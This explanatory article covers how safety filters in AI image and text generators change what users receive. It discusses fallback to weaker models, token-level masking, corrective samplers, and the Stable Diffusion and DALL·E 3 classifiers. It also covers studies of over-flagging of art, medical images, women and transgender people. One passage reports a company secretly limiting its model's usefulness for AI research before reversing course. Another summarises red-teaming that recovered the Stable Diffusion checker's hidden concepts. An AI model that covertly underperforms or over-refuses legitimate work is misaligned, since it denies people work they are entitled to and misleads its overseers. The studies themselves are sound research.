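Like unlimited retries, editing preserves the mix of prompts if every request ends in a picture, but it redistributes the rejected probability differently. If an editor replaced each flagged bikini with a T-shirt, users would receive 60% wetsuits, 35% T-shirts and 5% bikinis. Retrying would share the flagged 5% among all three kinds of picture, in proportion to each kind's share of the pictures that pass.

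### Handing the request to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 uses substitution for text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). At launch, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and the service told the user about the switch. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, knowing that they would flag some harmless requests. On average, they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

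That average combines very different rates across subjects, because most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch. Suppose 4% of sessions are about biology, all of them fall back to the weaker Opus 4.8, and no others do. Fable 5 then answers 96% of all sessions but none of the biology ones, so the distribution delivered to a biology student is that of Opus 4.8.

The mixture can also change while the main model stays the same. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Someone who asked about the same lab results twice might therefore have received an answer from Opus 4.8 in June and from Fable 5 in late August. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back, by then to a newer model, Opus 5.

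A single answer can come from two models. As Bricken and colleagues explain, a classifier sometimes fires after Fable 5 has written part of its reply. If the developer has set up automatic fallback, the service keeps the partial text and Opus 4.8 continues from there. The probability of the finished answer is the probability that Fable 5 writes the first part, multiplied by the probability that Opus 4.8 continues it with the rest. DALL·E 3's mixture was simpler because each picture came entirely from one run.

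According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a flagged request switches a conversation in the company's apps to the weaker Opus model, the conversation stays on Opus unless the user changes it back. Opus then answers later questions too, even if no classifier would have flagged them. The classifiers also check files and search results, so something the user never typed can cause the switch. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

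The apps label each answer with the model that wrote it. Developers can't rely on the marker for a switch, which Bricken and colleagues note is missing from later answers that go directly to Opus 4.8. Only the usage record reliably shows which model replied, so someone who tested "Fable 5" on biology questions without checking that record could end up grading Opus 4.8's answers.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy after researchers and developers objected. In a statement quoted on the blog of Willison (2026), a software developer, Anthropic explained that it had hidden the limits because people can probe visible safeguards, so those take longer to make robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause few false positives. It called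 that choice "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

### Checking word by word

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A filter can wait for the complete text or intervene at every token. The usual method for intervening is masking, where the software sets the probability of each forbidden next token to zero, rescales the others and draws from those. Masking avoids discarding finished texts, but it doesn't deliver the same distribution of texts as rejecting whole texts does.

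Suppose a model begins half of its texts with "Yesterday" and half with "Tomorrow". Only 1% of the "Yesterday" texts are acceptable, but all of the "Tomorrow" texts are. Out of 10,000 texts, exact rejection passes 50 "Yesterday" texts and 5,000 "Tomorrow" texts, so about 1% of the delivered texts begin with "Yesterday". Masking allows both words, because each can still lead to an acceptable text. Half of the delivered texts therefore begin with "Yesterday", and later masks force those texts into continuations that the model would otherwise rarely produce.

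Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, give the formula for the correct probabilities. If p(w) is the model's probability for the next word w, and c(w) is the chance that the model would go on to finish an acceptable text after w, then

correct probability of w = p(w)c(w) / Σ p(v)c(v)

where the sum covers every possible next word v. In the example, the two products are 0.5 × 0.01 and 0.5 × 1. Masking in effect replaces c(w) with 1 whenever any acceptable ending exists, however unlikely it is.

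Filtering word by word can lead a model to a dead end. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model writing about home loans could get as far as "a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it would then have to end the word there, with no natural way to continue.

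### Restoring the correct proportions

Calculating c(w) exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all acceptable endings, which is impractical for most rules. Several recent samplers avoid this calculation, each with different drawbacks.

Parys and colleagues keep whole-text rejection but waste fewer drafts. After each draft, their sampler records the forbidden tokens at every position the draft reached and never tries them there again. This removes only invalid texts, so the valid ones keep their relative odds and the sampler remains exact. When generating database queries, it needed 1.11 drafts per query, compared with 2.06 for ordinary rejection. Its queries returned the right result 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for masking. The method works poorly if violations appear only late in a text, or if the model hardly ever produces a valid one. For two of the models on one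 task, no exact method obtained 100 valid texts within 2,000 drafts.

Lipkin and colleagues' sampler writes several texts in parallel and gives each a weight. At every token, it estimates the share of the model's probability that falls on allowed tokens and multiplies the text's weight by that share. If every text that begins with "Yesterday" passes through a point where only 1% of the probability is allowed, its weight falls to 0.01, and "Yesterday" returns to about 1% of the total. The sampler also tends to drop texts with low weights and copy those with high ones. In a test on JSON, a format for structured data, the weights raised accuracy from 78.1% to 90.3% and the average time per example from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds. They brought no improvement on a pattern-matching task where the uncorrected method was already 99% accurate.

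Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked text and revise it repeatedly. At each step, the sampler rewrites everything after a random point under the mask, then accepts or rejects the result based on how probable it is under the model and how likely masking was to produce it. In the simplest version, which rewrites the whole text every time, the share of "Yesterday" in the example would fall from 50% to 25% after one step, 7% after three and 1% after ten. On a set of programming problems, the measured divergence from the model was 2.1 to 5.1 times smaller after ten steps than with masking alone, depending on the version. Ten steps require up to ten extra drafts for each text, but ordinary rejection can require far more. Under one set of rules, only 2 of 500 unrestricted drafts were valid.

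These samplers depend on rules that software can check partway through a text, such as a grammar. Predicting whether a half-written answer will turn out harmful is harder. Einbinder and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the chance that the model's finished answer will be safe, and exclude any next token whose estimate is below a threshold. With perfect estimates and a threshold of 0.5, this method would remove "Yesterday" completely, whereas exact rejection keeps it at 1%. If 60% of its continuations were safe, the method would leave "Yesterday" at 50%, whereas exact rejection would reduce it to 37.5%.

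In return, Einbinder and colleagues can limit how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. If the model answers every prompt safely with probability p, and the threshold is t, the share of safe answers affected is at most

t/(1 − t) × (1 − p)/p

For p = 0.9, the limit is 1.2% with a threshold of 0.1 and 11% with a threshold of 0.5. The formula assumes perfect estimates, so in practice the threshold is calibrated on answers already known to be safe. The sampler draws a fixed number of candidates for each token and, if all fail, uses the one with the highest safety score. It therefore always produces an answer, though some tokens may be below the threshold. On one dataset, the share of harmless answers rose from 84% to 93.5%.

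### Longer texts lose more

Small differences in a filter's error rates have a larger effect on longer texts. Suppose a filter checks each sentence separately and withholds the whole text if it flags any of them. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences about one subject and 2% about another, and the errors are independent. Of texts with 50 harmless sentences, 60.5% pass for the first subject (0.99^50) and 36.4% for the second (0.98^50). If the model writes about both subjects equally often, the second makes up 37.6% of the delivered texts. Its share would be 49.7% with one-sentence texts and 11.6% with 200-sentence texts. Long texts also become rarer relative to short ones within each subject.

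A model's own mistakes compound in the same way. Parys and colleagues found that a language model consistently put 2% to 8% of its probability on invalid tokens at positions deep in a text. If that happened at each of 50 positions, 36% of drafts would be valid at the 2% rate and 1.5% at the 8% rate.

Errors probably cluster within texts, since a filter that wrongly flags one sentence about breast cancer is likely to wrongly flag the next. At the same error rate per sentence, clustered errors block fewer texts than independent ones. In the extreme case, the filter would flag every sentence in 1% of texts and none in the rest, so 99% of texts would pass at any length. The error rate per sentence is therefore not enough to predict how many long texts pass.

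A service could regenerate only the flagged sentences instead of discarding whole texts. In the example with independent errors, it would replace at least one harmless sentence in 39.5% of the texts about the first subject and 63.6% of those about the second.

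## Why do body parts go missing from delivered images?

Most image filters accept or reject a whole picture, whereas a text service can replace one flagged sentence and keep the rest. A single visible feature, such as a bare breast, can therefore get an entire picture rejected. The pictures that pass tend to be those in which the feature is outside the frame, covered by clothing, drawn too loosely for the classifier to recognize, or missing from the body.

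Suppose a model draws 100 pictures for the prompt "a man stepping out of the shower", with these invented results:

| Picture | Model draws | Filter rejects | Users receive | Share of delivered pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full length, genitals visible | 40 | 38 | 2 | 3% |
| Cropped at the waist | 30 | 3 | 27 | 47% |
| Full length, in a towel | 20 | 0 | 20 | 34% |
| Full length, loose sketch | 10 | 1 | 9 | 16% |
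| Total | 100 | 42 | 58 | 100% |

Pictures cropped at the waist make up 30% of what the model drew but 47% of what users receive, although the filter doesn't crop pictures. The share that includes the man's legs and feet falls from 70% to 53% because the filter rejects full-length nudes, even though it has no rule against showing feet.

Rejecting flagged images can also favor bad anatomy. If the model sometimes draws smooth skin where the genitals should be, those images contain less of what the classifier detects, so they probably pass more often than correct ones.

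### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022, came with a filter of this all-or-nothing kind. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how the checker in version 1.4 operates:

1. The model finishes a picture.
2. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, converts the picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content.
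3. The checker measures how similar this embedding is to 17 stored ones, each of which represents an unwanted concept.
4. It also compares the picture with three "special care" concepts. If the picture is close enough to any of them, the checker lowers the thresholds for the other 17.
5. If the similarity to any of the 17 concepts is above that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With e for the picture's embedding, c for a concept's embedding and t for that concept's threshold, the checker rejects the picture if

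e·c / (|e| |c|) > t

for at least one of the 17 concepts. A single embedding describes the whole picture, so the checker has no way to find the offending part and black out only that.

The developers published the 17 embeddings without the words behind them to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern sex or nudity, and none concerns violence or gore. The three special-care concepts are depictions of children. The filter might therefore be more likely to reject a picture of a mother breastfeeding, because the baby could lower the thresholds that the bare breast has to stay under. Rando and colleagues did not test such a picture.

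Rando and colleagues found harmless pictures that the checker blocked. For the prompt "A photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool wearing a swimsuit", it blacked out the image in 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", so the swimsuit alone was evidently not the cause. They found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "NSFW" (not safe for work). Some abstract images were also close to the unwanted concepts, so a picture can trigger the checker without showing a body.

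Having 17 separate thresholds increases the number of harmless pictures flagged by mistake. If each concept alone wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless pictures, the checker could wrongly flag up to 8.5%. The total would be lower if the concepts tended to flag the same pictures, which is likely when all of them concern sex.

More recent filters vary widely in how many harmless images they block. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on prompts from the collection later used for SafeEditor, including 200 harmless ones in a category for sexual content. In that category, a CLIP-based checker that the researchers added to Stable Diffusion 3.5 blocked 7.5% of its pictures. FLUX1.1-Pro, a commercial model with its own image filter, returned black images for 62%. Ordinary users would probably see fewer black images, because the filter was at its strictest setting and the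 prompts had been selected partly because another model tended to refuse them. The low figure for Stable Diffusion 3.5 doesn't show that its checker was accurate, since it blocked only 16.5% of the prompts that asked for harmful sexual content, compared with 99.5% for FLUX.

### How DALL·E 3's classifier finds small regions

OpenAI also built DALL·E 3's filter for racy images on CLIP. A small model takes a picture's CLIP embedding and returns a score. It learns from labeled examples instead of comparing pictures with a fixed list of concepts. OpenAI first labeled the pictures by running a text filter on their prompts, so some harmless pictures were labeled unsafe because their prompts looked unsafe. Relabeling the pictures with the help of a Microsoft image classifier cut the false positive rate on one test set from 16.9% to 9.6%.

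The classifier still missed pictures in which only a small area was explicit. OpenAI therefore took 100,000 harmless pictures, cut out a random region covering 20% of each, and filled it with a racy picture. A classifier trained only on these might have learned to detect the edges of the patch. To prevent that, OpenAI made a second copy of each harmless picture with another harmless one pasted in the same place. Both copies had the same kind of edges, so the classifier could tell them apart only by the content of the patch.

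OpenAI also changed which parts of a finished picture the classifier checks. The classifier had checked only a square from the center, which leaves out the sides of a wide picture. OpenAI added a crop from each end and used the highest of the three scores.

OpenAI measured the results on 64 difficult explicit images, many with small offending regions. The classifier caught 31 before the pasted patches, 41 after them and 50 with the three crops. The final version of the classifier caught 93.9% of the racy images from an early trial of DALL·E 3, and 88.1% of those in the test set used to measure its false positive rate of 10.4%.

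Using three crops didn't change that false positive rate, perhaps because the test pictures were square, so all the crops were the same. On wide pictures, taking the highest of three scores can add false positives but can't remove any.

A filter that detects smaller regions discards more harmless content for each region it flags. If a nude statue fills a fifth of a picture of a museum, rejecting the picture also removes the visitors, paintings and building in the other four fifths. An earlier classifier might have missed the statue and let the whole picture through.

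### Nudes in art and medicine

Whether a nude statue should count as a violation depends on the policy. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, treated all artistic nudity as acceptable and tested three publicly available classifiers. One set of images consisted of 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored. The others were 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images. The classifiers flagged the following shares:

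| Classifier | Censored contemporary art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

The first two columns are false positive rates. The rates for contemporary art are probably higher than for nude art in general, because platforms had already removed all of those works, and two thirds are photographs or look like photographs. Private Detector flagged the least art but missed more than a quarter of the pornography.

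The three classifiers agreed on 60 of the contemporary works, flagging 5 and passing 55. Riccio and colleagues found the two groups about equally explicit, but the flagged works tended to show a body near the center with little around it. This is consistent with filters passing some compositions more often than others, although five pictures are very little evidence.

Artistic style also affected how often the classifiers flagged a painting. All three flagged 11 of 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose figures are more stylized. A filter that rejected only what all three flagged would pass 79% of the Serebriakovas and 94% of the Modiglianis. If a generator imitated both painters equally often, about 46% of the delivered pictures would be in Serebriakova's style. This is an inference from real paintings, and a generator's imitations might score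 differently.

Riccio and colleagues reduced the errors by comparing each picture with descriptions of art as well as pornography. They used CLIP, as the Stable Diffusion checker does, but supplied phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" alongside "Porn". With ten phrases, the method passed 84.7% of the censored works and caught 82.8% of the pornography. Two of the original classifiers caught more of the pornography.

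Three of the same researchers, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), also tested complete image generators. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, they sent 161 prompts to five services and recorded whether each service blocked the prompt or withheld pictures after generating them. The services interfered with 24% of the 805 attempts, most often by blocking the prompt. All five blocked every prompt containing the word "nude", including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Because the services refused these prompts before generating any pictures, we can't tell how their image filters would have treated the results.

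Midjourney blocked prompts for menstruation and a person giving birth, while the other four services intervened after generating pictures. Only DALL·E 3, used through Microsoft's Bing, delivered any pictures of birth. It returned two instead of the usual four, and both were wrong. Users received no correct picture of a birth, partly because a filter withheld some pictures and partly because the model drew the others badly. The audit ran each prompt only once per service, so its results don't show how often either happens.

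A company may intend for body parts to go missing from medical pictures. In 2023, OpenAI listed "nudity portrayed in a medical context" among the harmful, policy-violating outputs of an early version of DALL·E 3, and used such examples to improve the system. Under that content policy, rejecting an accurate picture of a breast examination is not a false positive.

Another operator could allow the same picture if its filter can follow a different policy. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested this ability on 265 images, nearly all of which were allowed under some of the supplied policies and forbidden under others. For instance, one policy permits nudity only in medical or educational contexts, while a family-safe policy forbids it everywhere. On a score that rewards a model only for handling such reversals correctly, Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and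 Llama Guard 4, a specialized safety model, scored 1.6. A model that Song and colleagues trained for the task scored 72.1. The scores combine seven kinds of risk, so performance on medical nudity alone could be better or worse. Still, a hospital that wrote a medical exemption into its filter's instructions would need to test whether the filter applied it.

### Wrong anatomy without a nudity rule

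Poor drawing can be mistaken for filtering, as tests of medical illustration show. In *Text to image generators for anatomical illustrations*, Pasli and Yücedağ Gündoğdu (2025) asked four systems for images of livers, spleens, kidneys, cadaver versions of those organs, and genitals. Microsoft Designer's policy blocked the cadaver organs and the genitals. ChatGPT, Google's ImageFX and Craiyon drew both, but with limited accuracy. A student could therefore get no usable diagram of the genitals from any of the four, although only one blocked the request.

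Models make similar mistakes with body parts that no nudity rule covers. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 direct tests of anatomical and medical images. In one, health professionals judged 80.8% of DALL·E 3's pictures of normal and malformed hearts incorrect or fabricated. In another, four generators all made important errors in drawings of the skull and face, including errors in the small openings that nerves pass through.

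Image generators also make mistakes when drawing hands. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, four of the generators matched the control images on detail and clarity, with scores of about 2. Every generator scored below the control on anatomical realism and accuracy, and the best, DALL·E, averaged only 0.80. Wang and colleagues point out that general image collections contain relatively little well-labeled medical illustration, which would explain such errors even if no filter were involved.

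Policies can also remove subjects that involve no nudity. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* describes requests for a photo of a patient's face, with the disease named. Company guidelines ruled out such pictures in ChatGPT, Gemini and Stable Diffusion, so the researchers had to use four other generators.

The evidence on breast health concerns what a model draws, not what a filter removes. *Artificial Intelligence and Esthetics*, a review of AI in plastic surgery, describes a test of Craiyon with prompts such as "beautiful breasts". Observers judged all of the breast pictures sexually suggestive and the breasts oversized in 83% of them. If a model also tended to draw breasts this way for a prompt about self-examination, even an accurate filter would reject many of the results. No published study appears to have tested such a prompt with a filter on and off.

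### The cropped men of 2024

The most detailed figures on missing anatomy come from Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*. They tested ten popular versions of Stable Diffusion, five from Hugging Face and five from Civitai, and ran every prompt 20 times on each. Ten of the prompts asked for male nudity and ten for female nudity, giving 2,000 pictures for each sex.

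Of the male nudes, 54.15% were cropped at the waist. Genitals were covered or missing in only 18.4% of the female nudes. Among the male nudes that showed genitals, 12% had a vulva instead of a penis, and others had a mixture of the two.

This looks like the shower example, but an output filter probably did not cause it. Schneider and Hagendorff found no refusals or safety measures in any of the ten models. They don't mention whether they switched off the checker that normally accompanies versions 1.4 and 1.5, so it may have been running for those two. But even if it was, and all 400 male nudes from those versions were cropped, the other eight models would still have cropped 683 of their 1,600, or 43%.

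The pictures of women are further evidence against a filter as the cause. More than four fifths of the female nudes showed genitals, which the checker was meant to catch. A filter could produce the difference between the sexes only if it flagged men much more readily, but two of the three classifiers in the art study wrongly flagged women more often.

A filter also can't cause a model to draw a man with a vulva, though it could make that error more common among the delivered pictures by rejecting correct anatomy more often. Schneider and Hagendorff suspect that the training data contained more female nudity than male, including many pictures of vulvas but few of penises. They did not examine the training data, so this is a plausible guess. If it is right, someone may have filtered the data before training, or the original collection may have contained few male nudes.

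### A comparison that would settle it

With an open model, researchers could measure the filter's contribution. They would generate, say, 2,000 pictures with the checker off, then run the checker on all of them. People who did not know the checker's decisions would record whether each picture was cropped, whether it showed genitals and whether the anatomy was correct. The full set would represent the model distribution, and the accepted pictures the delivered distribution for a service that makes one attempt per request.

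If 54% of the pictures were cropped in both sets, the checker would not be responsible for the cropping. If the share rose from 20% to 54%, the checker would account for most of the cropping. Under the odds rule, cropped pictures would then have to pass about 4.7 times as often as uncropped ones. If 95% of the cropped pictures passed, only about 20% of the uncropped ones could pass, and the checker would turn roughly 65% of all the pictures black. An effect that large would be hard to overlook in a study of 2,000 male nudes.

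The researchers could use the same labels to measure whether the filter had made wrong anatomy more common and how much harmless content it had removed. The test should include ordinary prompts, such as breastfeeding, self-examination and life drawing, because the filter may affect these differently from requests for explicit nudity. If a service retries, edits or steers its pictures, the researchers would also have to label the replacements.

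Only the company can run this test on a closed service, because outsiders never see the rejected pictures. OpenAI ran a similar test on ChatGPT Images 2.0 with hostile prompts. If it did the same with ordinary prompts and recorded which body parts each picture showed, it could measure how much of the missing anatomy in ChatGPT's pictures is due to the filter.

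## Which groups of people does output rejection remove?

If OpenAI also recorded who appeared in each picture, the same test could show whether its filter removes some groups of people more than others. A filter might reject more pictures of women than of men because the generator draws women in sexual ways more often. Or the classifier might wrongly flag more harmless pictures of women. For any group,

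share rejected = v·d + (1 − v)·f

where v is the share of the group's pictures that break a rule, d is the share of those violations that the filter catches, and f is the group's false positive rate.

Suppose a model draws women and men equally often, and the filter catches 90% of violations in both groups. If 10% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men break a rule, and the false positive rate is 2% for both, women make up 48.1% of the delivered pictures. Their share would be the same if 2% of the pictures in each group broke a rule and the false positive rate were 9.2% for women and 2% for men.

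The delivered share is the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. A company would have to change a generator that sexualizes women, but retrain a classifier that misjudges them. The misjudging classifier also removes 9.2% of the acceptable pictures of women instead of 2%.

### Generators that sexualize some groups

Early versions of Stable Diffusion drew people of some nationalities nude far more often than others. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) prompted the model with phrases such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries and generated 100 pictures for each. They used NudeNet, one of the classifiers that Riccio and colleagues later tried on art, to count the nudes. It detected exposed genitals in more than 75% of the pictures for Japan, compared with an average of 35%. Rates were generally higher for European, Asian and Oceanic countries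 than for African and American ones.

The model probably learned this from its training data. When Schramowski and colleagues looked up the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for the 50 countries.

Under a policy against nudity, a filter that rejected all of these nudes and nothing else would make no mistakes. But it would pass fewer than 25 of the 100 Japanese pictures, compared with 65 of 100 for a country with the average rate of nudity. If users sent the two prompts equally often, less than 28% of the delivered pictures would show Japanese people. The effect on ordinary prompts would be smaller, because Schramowski and colleagues chose an ambiguous wording to expose the model's biases.

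Newer versions still seem to treat women and men differently. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used tamer prompts, such as "Front photo of a happy Black woman", to generate 13,200 pictures each with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, divided evenly among Asian, Black and White women and men. In both versions, women showed more skin around the neck, shoulders and cleavage, whichever adjective the prompt contained. An automated detector also flagged women at higher rates than men. Doh and colleagues also report the rates by race, but they highlight the difference between women and men.

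They warn that such detectors may themselves be biased against women, so the higher flag rates could come from the generator, the detector or both. The bare shoulders are better evidence about the generator, because people saw them directly in the pictures.

### Classifiers that misjudge some groups

One way to isolate the classifier's contribution is to test it on pictures that are all harmless, so that every flag is an error. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, did this with real photographs and three classifiers:

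- NSFW-CNN sorts pictures into five categories and flags those with a pornography score above 0.7. Researchers have used it to filter image datasets.
- CLIP-classifier is a small network that scores a picture's CLIP embedding, also with a threshold of 0.7. The organization LAION released it so that users could filter LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images.
- CLIP-distance is the checker that comes with Stable Diffusion.

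The photographs came from two collections, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and MSCOCO. Annotators had labeled the people in both by apparent gender and skin tone, and those in GCC also by age. Leu and colleagues used only photographs in which everyone belonged to the same group, which left 11,106 from GCC and 11,628 from MSCOCO for the comparison by gender. The first two columns of percentages below are their results. The last column is a calculation of what would happen if a generator produced equal numbers of pictures of women and men, all the pictures were harmless, and the classifier made the same errors on them.

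| Classifier and photo set | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | Women's share of delivered pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSFW-CNN, GCC | 1.25% | 0.21% | 49.7% |
| NSFW-CNN, MSCOCO | 0.83% | 0.24% | 49.9% |
| CLIP-classifier, GCC | 18.53% | 0.66% | 45.1% |
| CLIP-classifier, MSCOCO | 5.12% | 0.80% | 48.9% |
| CLIP-distance, GCC | 5.55% | 4.11% | 49.6% |
| CLIP-distance, MSCOCO | 1.25% | 1.24% | 50.0% |

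On GCC, CLIP-classifier passes 81.47% of the pictures of women and 99.34% of the pictures of men. If equal numbers of each are generated, the odds rule puts women at 45.1% of the delivered pictures (81.47/180.81). The classifier flags women 28 times as often as men, but the delivered share depends on the ratio of the pass rates, which is only 0.82.

CLIP-classifier, which had the worst result, is meant for filtering datasets. The checker that screens Stable Diffusion's images would barely change the balance, even on GCC. If someone used CLIP-classifier to filter the output of a generator that depicted women at the same rate as these GCC photographs, women's share would fall from 36.3% to 31.9%.

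NSFW-CNN flagged women about six times as often as men on GCC and 3.5 times as often on MSCOCO. Doh and colleagues appear to have used the same detector on their generated pictures, though they counted more of its categories as unsafe. Part of the difference they found between women and men could therefore be due to the detector's error.

The rates also depend on what people are doing in the photographs. CLIP-classifier flagged 18.5% of the women in GCC but only 5.1% of those in MSCOCO. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), the source of the GCC labels, found that 42.8% of the women in its sample were posing, compared with 21% of the men, and 5.1% of the women were doing sports, compared with 26.9% of the men. If the classifier tends to flag posed pictures, it will flag more women in GCC even if it treats posing men and women alike. A generator's pictures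 would have their own mix of poses and clothes, so its error rates could be higher or lower than any in the table.

### Skin tone and age

All three classifiers wrongly flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin:

| Group and photo set | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter skin, GCC | 0.73% | 8.35% | 5.19% |
| Darker skin, GCC | 0.10% | 1.91% | 1.62% |
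| Lighter skin, MSCOCO | 0.49% | 2.35% | 1.59% |
| Darker skin, MSCOCO | 0.22% | 1.18% | 0.74% |
| Ages 0–14, GCC | 1.07% | 1.21% | 9.13% |
| Ages 15–29, GCC | 0.91% | 12.31% | 6.79% |
| Ages 30–64, GCC | 0.37% | 3.52% | 3.99% |
| Ages 65 and over, GCC | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.83% |

If images showed equal numbers of people with lighter and darker skin, filtering at the GCC error rates would raise the share with darker skin to 51.7% with CLIP-classifier and 50.9% with Stable Diffusion's checker. False positives from these two filters would therefore not make people with darker skin rarer. GCC had only 1,048 photographs of people with darker skin, and MSCOCO had 1,358. NSFW-CNN wrongly flagged one of these photographs in GCC and three in MSCOCO, so the size of its gap between skin tones is very uncertain.

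Stable Diffusion's checker made the most errors on children, flagging 68 of 745 photographs. Many of the children flagged by each of the three classifiers were babies who were naked or wearing only diapers. The checker's lower thresholds for pictures that resemble depictions of children may have contributed to its errors. Leu and colleagues swap the age results for CLIP-classifier and CLIP-distance in their discussion, so the figures above come from their table of rates.

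If a generator drew the four age groups equally often, the checker would lower children's share of delivered pictures from 25% to 24.3%. CLIP-classifier would lower the share of people aged 15 to 29 from 25% to 22.9%.

### Faces, food and hands

To find out what caused the false alarms, Leu and colleagues made heat maps showing which parts of each picture most affected the score. For the two classifiers based on CLIP, they hid random parts of a picture and recorded how the result changed. For NSFW-CNN, they used a method that calculates each region's influence from the network's internal values.

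CLIP-classifier responded mainly to faces, especially women's. In one photograph, it focused on a woman's face although a man beside her was showing much more skin. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those had features that people associate with femininity. NSFW-CNN often flagged pictures of hands and of people eating, particularly women, perhaps because such pictures are close-ups that show a lot of skin.

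Stable Diffusion's checker also flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts. For doughnuts, the heat maps centered on the hole. When someone was eating, the checker responded more to the food than to the mouth. Its errors were therefore less related to women than CLIP-classifier's were, which is consistent with the small gap between its rates for women and men.

CLIP-classifier also flagged only 1 of 11,685 photographs without people, compared with 7.5% of the GCC photographs. If someone used it to screen a generator's output, it would reject almost no landscapes but a noticeable share of portraits of women. Prompting for modest clothing might not help much, because the image would still show the face.

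### Many women among the rejects, little change overall

Garcia and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its checker together by generating one picture from the caption of each of 4,614 GCC photographs. Women appeared in 35.04% of the original photographs, but the captions of those photographs led to 51.61% of the flagged pictures. They found no prominent differences by age, skin tone or ethnicity.

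The checker flagged only 36 pictures, so chance could explain the difference. The published percentages fit a total of 31, of which 16 came from captions for women. If those 31 flags had fallen on captions at random, at least 16 would have come from captions for women about 4% of the time.

Even if the disparity is real, it hardly changes what users receive. Removing the flagged pictures lowers the share of pictures generated from women's captions from 35.0% to 34.9%. If all 36 flagged pictures had come from women's captions, the share would have fallen only to 34.5%.

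To see why, let s be a group's share of all pictures, r its share of the rejected ones, and R the overall rejection rate. Then

change in the group's share = −R(r − s) / (1 − R)

Here r − s is 16.6 percentage points, but the rejection rate R is less than 1%, so women's share falls by about a tenth of a point. With the same r − s and a rejection rate of 10%, it would fall by 1.8 points. With a rejection rate of 62%, which is FLUX1.1-Pro's rate on the harmless sexual-content prompts in the OVERT test, it would fall from 35% to 8%.

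A filter can remove a large fraction of a rare group's pictures while barely changing the group's share of the total. If a group appears in 1% of pictures, and the filter rejects half of those and nothing else, the overall rejection rate is only 0.5% and the group's share falls by about half a percentage point.

Garcia and colleagues could not tell whether the generator or the checker caused the disparity. They also classified each flagged picture by the person in the original photograph, but the generated picture might show someone else. When a caption used a neutral word such as "person", Stable Diffusion tended to draw White men. The share of women in the delivered pictures is therefore unknown.

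Error rates measured on photographs may not apply to a generator's pictures. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 4.7% of Leu and colleagues' GCC photographs, but only 0.8% of the pictures that Garcia and colleagues generated from GCC captions. The two sets of photographs were not identical and the software versions differed, but a sixfold difference suggests that the generated pictures contained less that would trigger the checker than the photographs did.

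### Text guardrails and identity

Language models have similar filters, often called guardrails, which read a request or a reply and label it safe or unsafe. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three of them in June: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge. They took sentences from web pages, grouped them by the people mentioned and submitted them as if a user had written them. The guardrails flagged these shares:

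| Guardrail | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

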